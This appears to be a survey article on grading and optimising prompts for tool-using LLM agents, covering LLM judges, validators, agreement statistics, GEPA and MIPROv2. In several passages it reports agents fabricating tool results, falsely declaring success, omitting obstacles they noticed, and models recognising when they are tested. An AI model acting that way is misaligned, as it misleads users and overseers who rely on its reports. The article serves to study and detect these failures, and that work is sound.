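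The RetryRealistic monitor does better on this test. The number of correct answers rose for three of the four agents, which withholding answers alone can't achieve. The result for Claude Haiku is less clear, because its correct answers fell by 5.7 points while its fabrications fell by 6.9. Withholding answers at random until correct answers fell by 5.7 points would have removed only about 1.7 points of fabrication, so the monitor was still selective for Haiku. Whether the trade is worth it depends on how much more a wrong refund costs the shop than an unanswered customer does.

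### Recoveries and obstacles that the agent doesn't mention

An agent can also reach the right answer after receiving a bad tool output without mentioning the problem. *When Tool Outputs Go Wrong* started from successful runs on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. The researchers replaced one important tool output with a false, missing or irrelevant one, then let the agent continue with working tools. Across 3,175 runs, 87.5% of those judged still reached the correct answer, and 54.8% did so without acknowledging that the earlier evidence was wrong. The agents often noticed missing or plainly irrelevant evidence but usually missed false evidence that read well.

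The choice of model mattered most in this study. GPT-4.1 recovered in 94% to 98% of cases and Llama-3.3-70B in 71% to 78%. These rates are much higher than in RetryRealistic, probably because the later calls worked and the agents had already solved every question once. The models may also have known some of the answers from training, which isn't possible for a question about order 4417.

When an agent recovers from a tool error without reporting it, the user in that run isn't harmed. But the shop would not learn from the agent's replies that `get_order` sometimes returns the wrong order, and the agent might not recover from the same error for the next customer.

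Current models also leave out problems that they have noticed. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that in two tests the new models failed more often than GPT-6 Astra to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. They scored about the same on most other alignment tests. The accompanying safety report, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, calls these "known obstacles", so this fault differs from silent ingestion, where the agent doesn't realise that anything is wrong. Mowshowitz doubts that similar scores mean similar behaviour, because GPT-6.2 Astra shows more signs of recognising when it is being tested. Injected faults may help a model recognise a test.

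According to OpenAI, extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce the omissions. A prompt can help because the model already has the information and only has to report it. A grader can look for these omissions by listing the failed calls in the trace and checking whether the final answer mentions each one the agent didn't work around.

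## How far can the graders themselves be trusted?

The problems a grader can find depend first on which parts of the run it receives. In the kettle run, the agent paid a refund without calling `check_policy` and told the customer that the policy allowed it.

| Grader | What it works from | Can it find the missing policy check? |
|---|---|---|
| String matching | The final answer and a reference text | No, because the answer contains the expected words |
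| LLM judge | Whatever the developer puts in its prompt | Only if the prompt includes the tool calls, and not reliably |
| Human annotator | Whatever the developer shows the annotator | Only if that includes the tool calls |
| Executable check | Calls, arguments, outputs or the final database | Yes, if somebody wrote a rule for it |

In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat et al., 2026), experts read 496 complete traces from four tool-calling benchmarks and disagreed with the official verdict on 92 of them (18.5%). For the two benchmarks graded mainly by code, the error rate was 9.8% on τ²-Bench's retail tasks and 20.0% on BFCL. For the two that use LLM judges, it was 13.5% on MCP-Atlas and 30.5% on LiveMCPBench.

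The grading code usually worked as written, but its author had chosen the wrong thing to check. In one task, a customer cancelled two flight reservations and asked what the other upcoming flights cost. The agent correctly answered $708. The run failed because the test searched for the text "1628", a total that included the cancelled flights. In another task, a customer wanted to return two orders, and the agent handed the conversation to a human without returning either. That run passed because the test checked for an unchanged database rather than for the returns.

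### A validator that recomputes the correct output

*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, by Gurram, compares several graders on the same traces. Most of its simulated tools always return the same output for the same arguments, so code can later compute what a correct run should have received.

The benchmark's stored references don't contain the answers. A typical one reads "Weather analysis for Mumbai". The original substring rule accepts an answer if the first 20 characters of the reference appear near the start of the answer, or if the answer contains any of the first three reference words longer than three letters. An answer with an invented temperature therefore passes as long as it mentions Mumbai.

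Gurram's structured validator derives the required calls from the query instead, and applies four tests:

| Test | Condition for passing |
|---|---|
| Tools | The agent executed every required call, in the right order where order matters |
| Parameters | The arguments that ran match the query |
| State | The agent made exactly the expected writes |
| Answer | Every required value is present, and the correct tool output or the query supports every value given |

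A trace counts as correct only if it passes every test that applies. The table compares the validator with the substring rule and with a majority vote of three LLM judges, which were given the vague references.

| Model | Substring rule | Three judges | Validator |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 54.3% | 48.6% | 77.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 71.2% | 34.0% | 69.3% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 74.2% | 43.1% | 66.3% |
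| GPT-4.1-nano | 60.8% | 20.6% | 56.5% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 68.3% | 30.4% | 47.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.6% | 28.1% | 32.7% |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 63.4% | 29.4% | 5.6% |

Each model has 306 traces, except o3-mini, which has 35. Gemini-2.0-Flash executed no tool in 94% of its traces because the harness discarded its tool request whenever it wrote a final answer in the same completion. Its score under the substring rule was still 63.4%, higher than that of o3-mini, which the validator ranked best. The substring rule's ranking of the models and the validator's have a correlation of only 0.14, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

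When Gurram replayed 10,396 stored tool calls, the simulator reproduced every output, so the validator's expected outputs seem sound. The rules that extract values from queries and answers are less certain, since Gurram developed them while looking at some of the same data. The method also needs tools that can be replayed. The shop could replay calls against a test database that it resets before each run, but not against live stock levels.

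### Why annotators can agree and still be wrong

Raw agreement is misleading when most verdicts are the same. Two graders who each fail 90% of traces at random will agree on 82% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of traces on which the two graders agree, and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance, given how often each grader passes a trace. For example, *AgentLTL* (2026), a framework for checking traces against procedural rules, includes an automatic check of whether an answer is based on tool outputs. The check agreed with an LLM judge on 77.6% of 1,917 traces. But it accepted 20.9% of the answers and the judge accepted 6.4%, so chance alone would produce 75.4% agreement (0.209 × 0.064 + 0.791 × 0.936), and kappa is only 0.09.

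Kappa also tends to fall when one verdict is much more common than the others. *iOSWorld* (2026), a benchmark for phone agents, notes this about its own figures. Two kappas are therefore hard to compare if the pass rates differ.

Gurram had three people label 100 traces. They agreed unanimously on 91, and their kappa, calculated with a version for more than two graders, was 0.877. The validator could score 85 of the traces and disagreed with the annotators' majority on 18 of those. An adjudicator compared these 18 with the recomputed tool outputs, which supported the validator in 16 cases, supported the annotators in none, and were ambiguous in two.

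In eight of the 18, the agent ran no tool but described a plausible result. In four, the agent rightly refused to book an occupied slot or cancel an event that didn't exist, and the annotators marked it wrong because the reference assumed the action had happened. They saw the same vague references as the LLM judges. Their agreement shows that they applied the same standard, but that standard can still be wrong. If three people read only the kettle agent's reply beside the reference "Refund issued for order 4417", all three would probably pass it.

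The adjudication somewhat favours the validator, because one person did it using the same recomputed outputs that the validator relies on, and nobody re-examined the 67 traces on which the validator and the annotators agreed. Even so, a trace with no tool calls is enough to show that the agent didn't look up the weather.

LLM judges varied much more than the annotators did. Across 17 combinations of model and prompt, their kappa with the human majority ranged from 0.21 to 0.72. Changing only the prompt moved a single judge's kappa by 0.23 to 0.39. The 0.72 is probably too high, because Gurram wrote that prompt after inspecting the sample. Voting didn't help, since the three judges together reached 0.41 and the best of them reached 0.54 alone. Some of the human labels were also wrong, so a judge that scored those traces correctly would have agreed less with the human majority.

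### When the reference is wrong

Gurram also checked the benchmark's reference call sequences against the queries and found that the two contradicted each other in 360 of 945 tasks (38%). The program that generated the tasks had often drawn random values for the query and then new ones for the reference, so the query could name one product and the reference another. Other references ignored conditions in the query, such as "if it is in stock".

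Scoring against these sequences lowered average accuracy from 46.8% to 27.5%. The models' ranking stayed mostly the same, with a correlation of 0.90, so someone only comparing models might not notice the problem. It would do more harm to a developer who reads failed traces to revise a prompt, because many of those traces would contain no mistake.

An LLM judge may not correct a bad reference. In *Judges Follow the Reference*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested judges that decide whether an argument in a tool call is right. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a judge scores a randomly chosen correct value above a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In one test, they placed the source of the correct value past the cutoff of the judge's input and left a wrong value visible. AUROC for four judges fell from at least 0.92 to between 0.40 and 0.49.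 When three of those judges received the full history, their AUROC recovered to at least 0.98.

Ma and colleagues also gave judges a written reference and replaced the correct value in it with a wrong one. On two benchmarks, the share of correct values that the judges accepted then fell by 15 to 57 percentage points. The judges were open models of up to 27 billion parameters and two specialised scoring models, so today's strongest models may be less affected by a wrong reference. In the shop's case, a judge might reject a correct $48.00 refund because somebody had typed $84.00 into the test.

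### A real change that judges barely register

To test how well each grader measures a known change, Gurram made agents worse on purpose. Each model ran the same task twice. In one run, the harness replaced an argument in the first tool call with a valid but wrong one, such as Manchester instead of London. The harness made the change after the model had written the call, so the agent could discover the error only from the output. There were 1,085 pairs of runs from seven models.

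| Grader | Wrong answers in normal runs | Wrong answers after the change | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validator | 52.4% | 74.5% | +22.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini as judge | 51.4% | 56.0% | +4.6 |
| Three judges | 67.2% | 69.7% | +2.5 |

The 95% confidence interval for the three judges runs from −0.2 to 5.6 points, so a developer who relied on them couldn't be sure anything had changed. The judges had already marked most of the normal runs wrong, so few answers could go from right to wrong. The substring rule found 3.2 points fewer errors after the change, because an answer about the wrong city still contains other words from the reference.

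A small part of the validator's result follows from its definition, since it fails any run in which the wrong argument is never corrected. Of the 286 pairs that went from right to wrong, at most 22 failed on the argument alone. In most of the others, the answer also contained unsupported values or the agent never completed the required calls. In the 376 pairs where all the calls in the altered run executed without an error, the validator found 44.7 points more wrong answers, and the three judges found 9.6 points more.

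A weak grader could miss an improvement in the same way. Suppose a new prompt stops the refund agent from looking up the wrong order. The agent might handle many more requests correctly while the judge's score hardly changes, so the developer would discard the prompt.

### Can judges catch false claims of success?

Advani tested whether LLM judges can tell when an agent has falsely declared success. The test set had 295 τ²-Bench runs, with roughly equal numbers of false successes, true successes and honest failures. Five judge models read the runs under five conditions:

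- the whole run
- the run without the agent's last message
- the whole run with a checklist to work through first
- only the user's requests and the tool calls and outputs
- the whole run with an instruction to go through it turn by turn

Three of the judges also received the full task specification, including the expected actions. No combination reached an AUROC above 0.64 for separating false successes from true ones. A classifier that counts words and word pairs reached about 0.83 on tasks it hadn't been trained on. Its AUROC fell below 0.70 when it was transferred between airline and retail conversations, so the shop would have to label some of its own runs to train one.

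Advani also reports how many false successes each method would find if a person reviewed the 10% of runs it rated most suspicious. The best judge found 13% of the false successes and the classifier 72%. This comparison is unfair to the judge because nearly half of the runs it scored were false successes, so even a perfect judge could have found only about 21% of them by flagging a tenth of the runs. The classifier's figures imply that only about 7% of the runs it scored were false successes. The classifier still has a clearly higher AUROC, which doesn't depend on this proportion.

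Advani attributes the misses mainly to confident closing language. On a scale from 0 to 1, three judges rated runs with such language 0.27 to 0.36 more complete than runs in which the agent admitted failure. Some of that gap is expected, since an admitted failure is easier to recognise. Removing the closing message is a better test of the explanation, and it helped only a little, raising the best judge from 0.58 to 0.64 and making one of the others worse. Confident language therefore probably explains only some of the misses.

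A second experiment, on coding agents that use personal apps, gave a best AUROC of 0.54, but it adds little. Judges assessed whether the agent had completed its task, and the AUROC measured how well their scores separated false successes from honest failures. The agent had failed in both cases, so a perfect judge would have had no reason to score them differently.

Mo, Chen and colleagues (2025) report a more reassuring result in *LiveMCPBench*, a benchmark with 95 everyday tasks and 527 tools. The judge receives the task, a list of key points that a successful run must cover, the agent's answer, the tool descriptions and the history of tool calls. It is instructed to fail an agent that takes information from memory instead of from a tool. Of 814 calls by Claude Sonnet 4, 9% involved a hallucination. The judge caught the hallucination in eight of the 11 cases where it could have been misled,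 and hallucinated tool use caused a wrong verdict in only 1.6% of runs.

That figure covers only invented calls and outputs. The same judge disagreed with people on about 21% of the runs by two Claude agents. In 45% of those disagreements, or more than 9% of all the runs, it had accepted the agent's mistaken conclusion that it had finished or had the information it needed. In one such run, the agent created the required file without obtaining the information meant for it, and the judge passed the run because the file existed. The two studies therefore conflict less than they first seem to, because a judge with the call history can often spot an invented call but has more trouble when an agent makes real calls and wrongly concludes that it has finished.

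### Calibrating a judge

To calibrate a judge, a developer compares its verdicts with labels that people have checked carefully, and adjusts the judge until they agree well enough. The labelled traces should include the faults that matter most. For the shop, that means including the kettle run and a run in which `check_policy` returned "not eligible" but the agent paid anyway.

The people who label the traces need to see the tool calls, their full outputs and the database changes. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work with images, gave its annotators exactly the information its judge had, including the database changes, so any disagreement came from judgement and not from missing evidence. Giving annotators and judges the same information isn't enough, though. Gurram's annotators and judges saw the same references, but those references didn't contain the answers.

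It also helps to ask the judge about one criterion at a time. In *SkillForgeBench* (2026), which tests whether agents follow written skill instructions, a judge made 941 separate decisions on 50 tasks. It agreed with human judgments on about 96% of them, with a kappa of at least 0.90. Two runs of the judge differed on 3.3% of the decisions, almost as often as either differed from the human. Better instructions therefore might not have raised agreement much.

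Code should check every criterion it can, such as whether `check_policy` returned "eligible" before the payment, and the judge should assess only the rest. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, argues for a similar division in automatic prompt revision, where a failed mechanical check should override the judge's approval. Vaghasiya and colleagues built a benchmark in which the judge can't overturn a failed state check. Its verdicts matched the experts' in 401 of 420 cases and were too strict in the other 19. Agreement was higher than in the four benchmarks they audited, but the tasks were also different, so this doesn't prove that the design caused the improvement.

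Once the judge works well enough, the developer should keep its wording and criteria fixed while comparing agents or prompts. The default scorer for LiveMCPBench has a model write new key points every time it runs. In 23 complete reruns with the same agent, Vaghasiya and colleagues got scores from 57.9% to 76.8%, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points. The scorer may not have caused most of this spread, because the agent also ran again each time, and its own variation could produce a standard deviation of up to 4.7 points. But new criteria add noise that a developer can easily avoid.

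Small gains during calibration may also be noise. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) revised a judge's prompt about 50 times, and the judge's kappa with human reviewers rose from 0.37 to 0.55. Because kappa could vary by about 0.13 between runs of the same prompt, the paper tested changes one at a time and ignored small movements. It also checked the judge's reasoning and rejected edits that produced the right score for the wrong reason. Wahi revised a judge's rubric over six rounds and found that the gains levelled off, and that only fixing the order in which the judge wrote its output brought a reliable improvement.

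A calibrated judge can become unreliable even if nobody changes it. *PromptOps* (2026) uses the term "judge drift" for a fixed judge that agrees less with people because the cases it scores have changed. Anthropic reports that Descript, which has a video-editing agent, has people recalibrate its LLM graders periodically. The shop should repeat the comparison whenever it changes the judge, the tools, the refund policy or the agent's prompt, because a new prompt may produce replies that exploit a weakness in the judge. Rescoring the old labelled traces would show whether the judge has changed, but checking whether it still works on the agent's current behaviour requires newly labelled traces.

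## How are scores and traces turned into a revised prompt?

A developer has to find the cause of a low score before editing anything, because different causes need different repairs. *Sports Agent* (2026), which describes a system for answering questions about sports data, notes that an unsupported answer can come from gaps in the model's knowledge, an incomplete prompt or incorrect tool use.

### Finding the cause of a failed run

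A developer who reads failed traces by hand should look for the first wrong step in each, because the effects of an early bad decision may only appear many steps later (*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, 2026). If the agent refunds the wrong amount because it looked up the wrong order, labeling the failure "wrong amount" would point the developer to the refund instead of the lookup.

Grouping the traces by cause keeps the developer from changing the prompt because of a one-off failure. *From Failed Trajectories to Reliable LLM Agents* (2026) presents a harness-repair program that, for the same reason, merges diagnoses from several runs before it changes anything.

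*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends ruling out the test and the execution environment before blaming the agent. For the shop, the groups might look like this:

| What the failed traces have in common | Likely fault | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The model requested a tool, but the harness never ran it | Harness | Fix the parser |
| The customer only asked whether an order qualifies, but the reference includes `issue_refund` | Test | Correct the reference sequence |
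| The agent gave `check_policy` a customer number instead of an order | Tool description | Explain the arguments |
| The agent never requested `check_policy`, and the prompt doesn't name it | Prompt | Name the tool and say when to call it |
| The agent skips the check although the prompt and tool description are clear | Model | Try a stronger model, or have `issue_refund` enforce the check |

Editing the prompt is the wrong way to fix the first two faults. For example, a parser may discard a tool request whenever the model writes a final answer in the same completion. The model requests `issue_refund` and adds "I have returned $48.00 to your card", so the developer adds an instruction to the prompt never to report a refund before the tool confirms it. The model may then write "I am processing your refund". The parser still discards the request and the customer still gets no money, but a grader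 that looks for fabricated results may no longer flag the run.

If the reference sequence is wrong, editing the prompt to raise the score can make a good agent worse. Suppose a customer asks whether an order still qualifies for a refund, and the agent checks the policy and correctly says yes. The grader marks a step as skipped because the reference ends with `issue_refund`. Adding "Pay the refund whenever the order qualifies" to the prompt would raise the score, but the agent would start paying refunds to customers who had only asked whether they qualified.

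To test a diagnosis, the developer changes one thing and reruns the queries. If the developer rewrites the prompt and fixes the parser at the same time and the score improves, they can't tell which change helped. When the trace isn't enough to identify the cause, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* advises leaving the case unresolved and recording which observation is missing.

*ProbeAgent* (2026) automates much of this work. It validates the test's checker and reference solution, explains the failure, and then runs the same agent on similar tasks to see whether the error recurs. For the kettle run, these tasks could involve other damaged items with different prices and delivery dates. If the agent checks the policy in all of them, the missing check was probably a one-off.

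### How GEPA searches for a better prompt

A prompt optimiser automates the editing and retesting. It usually takes the test and the harness as given, so the developer should rule out faults there first. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, present an optimiser that many later studies use for comparison. It needs a starting prompt, training examples, a selection set, a grader and a limit on the number of runs. After scoring the starting prompt on the selection set, it repeats these steps:

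1. Choose a prompt from the pool, which at first contains only the starting prompt.
2. Run the agent with that prompt on a small batch of training examples (three in the paper's experiments).
3. Show a language model the prompt, the traces, the scores and any written feedback, and ask it for a rewrite.
4. Run the rewritten prompt on the same batch, and discard it if the average score hasn't improved.
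5. Otherwise, score it on the whole selection set and add it to the pool.

When the runs are used up, GEPA returns the prompt with the best average on the selection set.

Step 4 retests each rewrite because many rewrites make the prompt worse. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had Qwen models rewrite their own instructions in a simpler loop. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, but after that only 4% to 39% of rewrites beat the instruction then in use. A batch of three is too small to filter out bad rewrites reliably, though. Hu and Tang also found that GEPA's selection-set scores overstate its gains.

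For step 1, GEPA uses a Pareto frontier, which here means the prompts that have the best score on at least one query in the selection set. Suppose the shop's pool contains three prompts with these scores:

| Prompt | Torn jacket, eligible | Lamp delivered 40 days ago | Parcel enquiry | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: the original | 0.3 | 0.3 | **1.0** | 0.53 |
| B: "Call `check_policy` on every request" | **1.0** | **1.0** | 0.2 | 0.73 |
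| C: "Call `check_policy` before any refund" | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 |

B scores best on two queries and A on one, so GEPA bases its next edit on B with probability 2/3 and on A with probability 1/3. GEPA also drops any prompt if another scores at least as well on every query and better on at least one. It keeps both A and B because each beats the other on at least one query.

C has the best average score, so GEPA would return it if the search stopped now. But GEPA would never choose C for further editing, because C isn't the best on any single query. Under the usual definition of a Pareto frontier, C would also be on the frontier, because no other prompt scores at least as well on every query. The difference matters less with pass-or-fail scores, because a good all-round prompt will tie for best on many queries.

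The frontier is meant to keep the search from getting stuck on one prompt. Agrawal and colleagues compared it with always editing the prompt with the best average score. Across four tasks with the small model Qwen3 8B, the average score rose from 48.8 to 54.9 with that method and to 61.3 with the frontier.

### What GEPA achieved

The original study used six tasks, including answering questions that require information from several Wikipedia articles, solving competition mathematics problems, and rewriting requests to remove private information. It compared GEPA with MIPROv2, an earlier prompt optimiser, and with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that changes the model's weights instead of its prompt.

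| Method | Average score, GPT-4.1 Mini | Average score, Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting prompt | 53.0 | 45.2 |
| MIPROv2 | 58.7 | 47.8 |
| GRPO | not tested | 48.9 |
| GEPA | 65.2 | 54.9 |

GRPO used 24,000 runs per task, while GEPA used between about 1,800 and 7,100. GRPO scored 38% on the mathematics competition AIME, compared with GEPA's 32%.

Later tests reduce some of these leads. *Simplicity is Enough* (Dumitrescu, Rusu and colleagues, 2026) retested the prompts that the GEPA team had published for GPT-4.1 Mini, running each five times. On the instruction-following task, a variant of GEPA that merges prompts had originally beaten MIPROv2 by 56.0% to 49.2%, but in the retest they scored 51.7% and 51.6%. On AIME, GEPA's prompt had originally scored 59.3%, but no prompt in the retest averaged more than 50.7%. Dumitrescu and colleagues work for UiPath, which sells agent products, and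 were promoting their own optimiser, but repeated runs are a better basis for comparison than single ones.

The six original tasks also provide little evidence about an agent like the shop's, because code fixes the order of the steps in all of them. Two later studies applied GEPA to agents that choose their own tool calls. Dumitrescu and colleagues used business tasks, and *Coding Agents are Strong Prompt Optimizers* (Singh, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) used τ²-Bench.

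| Agent's task | Starting prompt | After GEPA |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance claim history | 57.3% | 90.3% |
| Meeting scheduling | 44.0% | 70.0% |
| Routing support requests | 75.5% | 75.5% |
| Product questions | 83.7% | 73.3% |
| τ²-Bench retail | 32.5% | 39.2% |
| τ²-Bench telecom | 19.2% | 17.5% |

GEPA greatly improved some agents and made others worse. In the support task, edits to the prompt kept disrupting the agent's tool calls, so GEPA returned the original prompt. The retail gain is uncertain because the test had only 40 tasks and scores varied by about seven points between repetitions.

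In all six cases GEPA used the same queries for training and selection, which may explain part of its poor results. When Singh and colleagues gave it a separate selection set, the retail score rose to 46.7%, but the telecom score fell further, to 15.8%. They blame GEPA's small batches. In 16 of 50 recorded telecom runs the agent had invented an argument for an identity lookup, and GEPA's prompts never addressed this. At that rate, though, about 69% of batches of three would contain at least one such run (1 − 0.68³), so the error probably appeared in the rewriting model's input, even if the batches didn't show how common it was.

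It is also unclear how much the frontier contributes. Dumitrescu and colleagues' own optimiser uses an agent to run the whole revision and keeps a single line of prompts, each revised from the one before. It roughly matched GEPA on most of the public tasks but did worse on insurance claims, where an early edit added an instruction to answer in plain text instead of through the required submission tool. Every later prompt kept that instruction, whereas GEPA can go back to another prompt in its pool.

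### MIPROv2 and worked examples

GEPA edits instructions. MIPROv2 also adds worked examples, which are sample inputs with good outputs that the developer places in the prompt. Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs*, describe the underlying method, MIPRO, in three stages:

1. It runs the program on training queries and saves steps from high-scoring traces as possible examples.
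2. A language model proposes several instructions, based on summaries of the data and the program and on some of the examples.
3. A statistical model predicts which combinations of instructions and examples will score well. MIPRO tests promising combinations on small batches, updates the predictions, and periodically scores the leaders on the full set.

Searching over combinations is useful because an instruction may work well with one set of examples and badly with another. But MIPRO writes all its candidates at the start, so if every proposed instruction leaves out the policy check, the search can't add it. GEPA can write a new instruction after each failure.

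The examples also depend on the grader. If the shop used only a state check, MIPRO could copy the kettle run into the prompt as an example of a good refund.

Opsahl-Ong and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B on seven tasks and found that examples alone usually helped more than instructions alone. The exception was a task with conditional rules, where the answer format depended on whether the answer was a person, a date or a place. On that task, the original prompt scored 6%, examples alone 10.4%, instructions alone 14.6%, and both together 23.3%. A refund policy is also mostly conditions, so the shop would probably need good instructions whatever examples it adds. Examples also make prompts longer. In Agrawal and colleagues' study, GEPA's prompts were up to 9.2 times shorter than MIPROv2's.

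### What the optimiser receives from each run

Feedback on a run can take four forms. The table shows what each would contain for the kettle run.

| Form | Content for the kettle run | Edit it could suggest |
|---|---|---|
| One number | 0.33 | "Be careful and follow the rules" |
| A score for each criterion | Final database 1, call sequence 0, supported answer 0 | "Complete every required call, and state only what the tools returned" |
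| Written feedback | "The agent never called `check_policy`, but said that the policy allows the refund" | "Call `check_policy` before `issue_refund`, and don't describe the policy without its result" |
| The full trace | The messages, three calls, their outputs and the final answer | "A recent delivery date doesn't prove that an order qualifies. Call `check_policy`" |

A single score doesn't show the optimiser what went wrong. Separate scores narrow the problem to the calls and the answer, and the written feedback identifies the missing tool. The trace shows the context of the mistake. In this example, the agent went straight from the order, delivered 9 days ago, to the payment, which suggests it may have judged eligibility by the date.

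A trace alone can be a poor guide to a skipped step because it doesn't show where the missing call should have been. Singh and colleagues describe a telecom task that required a bill payment, but the agent hadn't called the payment tool in any of the 50 recorded runs. GEPA's prompt had no rule about paying the bill, and the agent failed the task.

Traces, scores and written feedback work better together. GEPA can give its rewriting model all three, although the written feedback is optional and Biddulph and Carroll left it out of most of their experiments. In Agrawal and colleagues' question-answering task, the grader's feedback lists the documents the system still has to find. The shop's grader could also list missing tool calls. But if the reference sequence is wrong, the feedback will list a wrong call as missing, and the optimiser will make a harmful edit to the prompt without anybody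 looking at the trace.

Two experiments suggest that the full trace is worth including. *MoMHa* (2026) optimised harnesses for a synthetic text-classification task and reached 41.0% accuracy from scores alone, 34.9% from scores with a written summary, and 57.0% from full traces. The summaries may have left out which call caused the failure. Dumitrescu and colleagues also restricted what their optimiser could read:

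| Model that writes the edits, and task | Average score only | Score and feedback for each query | Full traces as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini, Wikipedia questions | 39.3% | 36.1% | 68.5% |
| GPT-5, Wikipedia questions | 66.8% | 66.6% | 68.2% |
| GPT-5, database queries | 76.5% | not reported | 77.1% |
| GPT-5, meeting scheduling | 36.1% | not reported | 71.1% |

The weaker model needed the traces, but GPT-5 did almost as well without them on two common kinds of task. Dumitrescu and colleagues think GPT-5 already knew how to write prompts for those tasks. On meeting scheduling, when GPT-5 edited the prompt using only the average score, the agent did worse than with the original prompt, which scored 51.4%. A model won't know a shop's private refund policy either, so the shop should supply traces even to a strong optimiser. Keeping scores separate may also help. In *Reflective Prompt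 Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, GEPA's held-out gain disappeared when a single number replaced the separate scores.

### Editing other parts of the agent

*MAS-PromptBench* (2026) applies GEPA to groups of agents by revising one agent's prompt at a time. It keeps the original prompts unless the new combination does better on the selection set.

An optimiser can also edit the tools. In *AT-AT*, Ravichandran, Tripathi and colleagues (2026) gave a coding agent recorded traces from a corrected version of τ²-Bench and let it change tool descriptions and code while the customer-service agent stayed the same. In one telecom example, a tool returned a customer's data usage and plan limit, leaving the agent to work out whether any data remained. The revised tool also returned the remaining amount. Similarly, the shop's `get_order` could return a note that only `check_policy` can determine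 eligibility. The agent would read this note just before deciding whether to pay.

Task completion rose by 7.25 percentage points in telecom. This was the only statistically significant gain in the comparison, which included GEPA applied to the tools but limited to one round of reflection. A version that could edit only the tool descriptions did substantially worse in telecom and airline tasks. This suggests that changing what a tool returns can matter more than describing it better. However, the restricted version also had to look for the traces in its files instead of receiving them in its opening message, which may have contributed to the gap.

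### What the search costs

GEPA uses most of its runs to score candidates on the selection set. If the shop has 240 selection queries, the first evaluation takes 240 runs. A rejected rewrite takes six runs, three before the edit and three after it, and an accepted one takes 246. Therefore, 2,000 runs would cover seven accepted prompts and six rejected ones. A smaller selection set allows more candidates but makes the choice between them less reliable. The deep-research study used only 24 selection tasks, so 240 runs were enough for six new candidates.

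The price depends on the model and the length of each run. Dumitrescu and colleagues put GEPA's cost with GPT-4.1 Mini at $64.50 for all six public tasks, based on October 2026 list prices. Singh and colleagues paid between $0.74 and $4.50 per prompt with a limit of 120 runs.

A longer prompt also makes every later request cost more. GEPA encourages long prompts by instructing its rewriting model to include specialised facts about the task, because the agent may not have them in future. In *Reinforced Agent* (2026), GEPA expanded the instructions for a model that reviews tool calls from 358 to 1,599 tokens, and scores on two parts of a benchmark rose by 1.5 and 2.8 points. In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026), a coding agent's prompt grew from five lines to 103 after one round of optimisation and 195 after the next, partly because GEPA had added file paths and error messages from individual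 training tasks.

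## Why does the score that selects a prompt overstate its gain?

The winning prompt's average on the selection set usually overstates its quality. Suppose the shop tests ten prompts on 16 queries, and each prompt would handle 75% of all customer requests correctly. If their mistakes are unrelated, the best of the ten will score about 90% on average, with the extra 15 points due to luck on those 16 queries.

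Candidate prompts differ in quality, so the winner is usually both somewhat better and somewhat luckier than the rest. Its gain therefore tends to shrink on new queries, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse. Hu and Tang measure this overstatement as the gain on the selection set minus the gain on held-out queries.

### Where the luck comes from

With the same prompt, an agent can pass a query on one run and fail it on the next. *AgentLens* ran one coding agent five times on each of 32 test cases. The agent passed 15 of them every time, failed one every time, and had mixed results on the other 16. Averaging cancels out some of this variation, but small gains are still hard to detect. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) estimates that detecting a gain of two percentage points takes about nine complete runs per agent, and detecting a gain of one point takes about 36. According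 to *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), that estimate comes from a study with 500 programming tasks, many more queries than most developers have.

The selection set is also a small sample of the requests that customers will send. Even if the agent behaved identically on every run, a prompt that handles damaged goods well would look better on a set that happened to include many cracked kettles. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates these two kinds of noise:

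total variance = variance between queries + average variance between runs of the same query

More runs of the same queries reduce only the second term. More queries reduce the effect of both on the average score.

Optimisers usually reuse one selection set for the whole search, so each new candidate is another chance for a high score by accident. A prompt that wins by luck then becomes the starting point for later edits. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes the winning prompt's score from the performance to expect if a developer repeated the whole search and used the resulting prompt on new queries.

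### How much of the winner's lead is luck

Hu and Tang give a formula for the expected overstatement when an optimiser writes several candidates and scores them on a fresh selection set:

overstatement = (1 − *h*²) × σ × κ

The formula needs three inputs besides the number of candidates. *s* is the standard deviation of the candidates' true effects, meaning how much they really differ. *v* is the noise variance per query, and *n* is the number of queries. The symbols in the formula then mean the following:

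- σ is the spread of the measured effects, √(*s*² + *v*/*n*). It combines real differences with noise.
- *h*² is *s*²/σ², the share of the variance in measured effects that comes from real differences.
- κ is the number of standard deviations by which the best of several random draws exceeds their average. It is about 1.03 for four candidates and 1.77 for 16.

The best candidate's measured lead over the average candidate is σ × κ. Only the fraction *h*² of that lead is real, so the score overstates the real lead by (1 − *h*²) × σ × κ.

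Suppose the optimiser writes four candidates whose true effects have a standard deviation of 2 points (*s* = 0.02), and the noise variance per query is 0.0576. With pass-or-fail scores, this is roughly the noise when any two candidates get different results on 11% or 12% of the queries. For 16 queries:

1. *v*/*n* = 0.0576/16 = 0.0036
2. σ = √(0.0004 + 0.0036) = 0.0632
3. *h*² = 0.0004/0.0040 = 0.1
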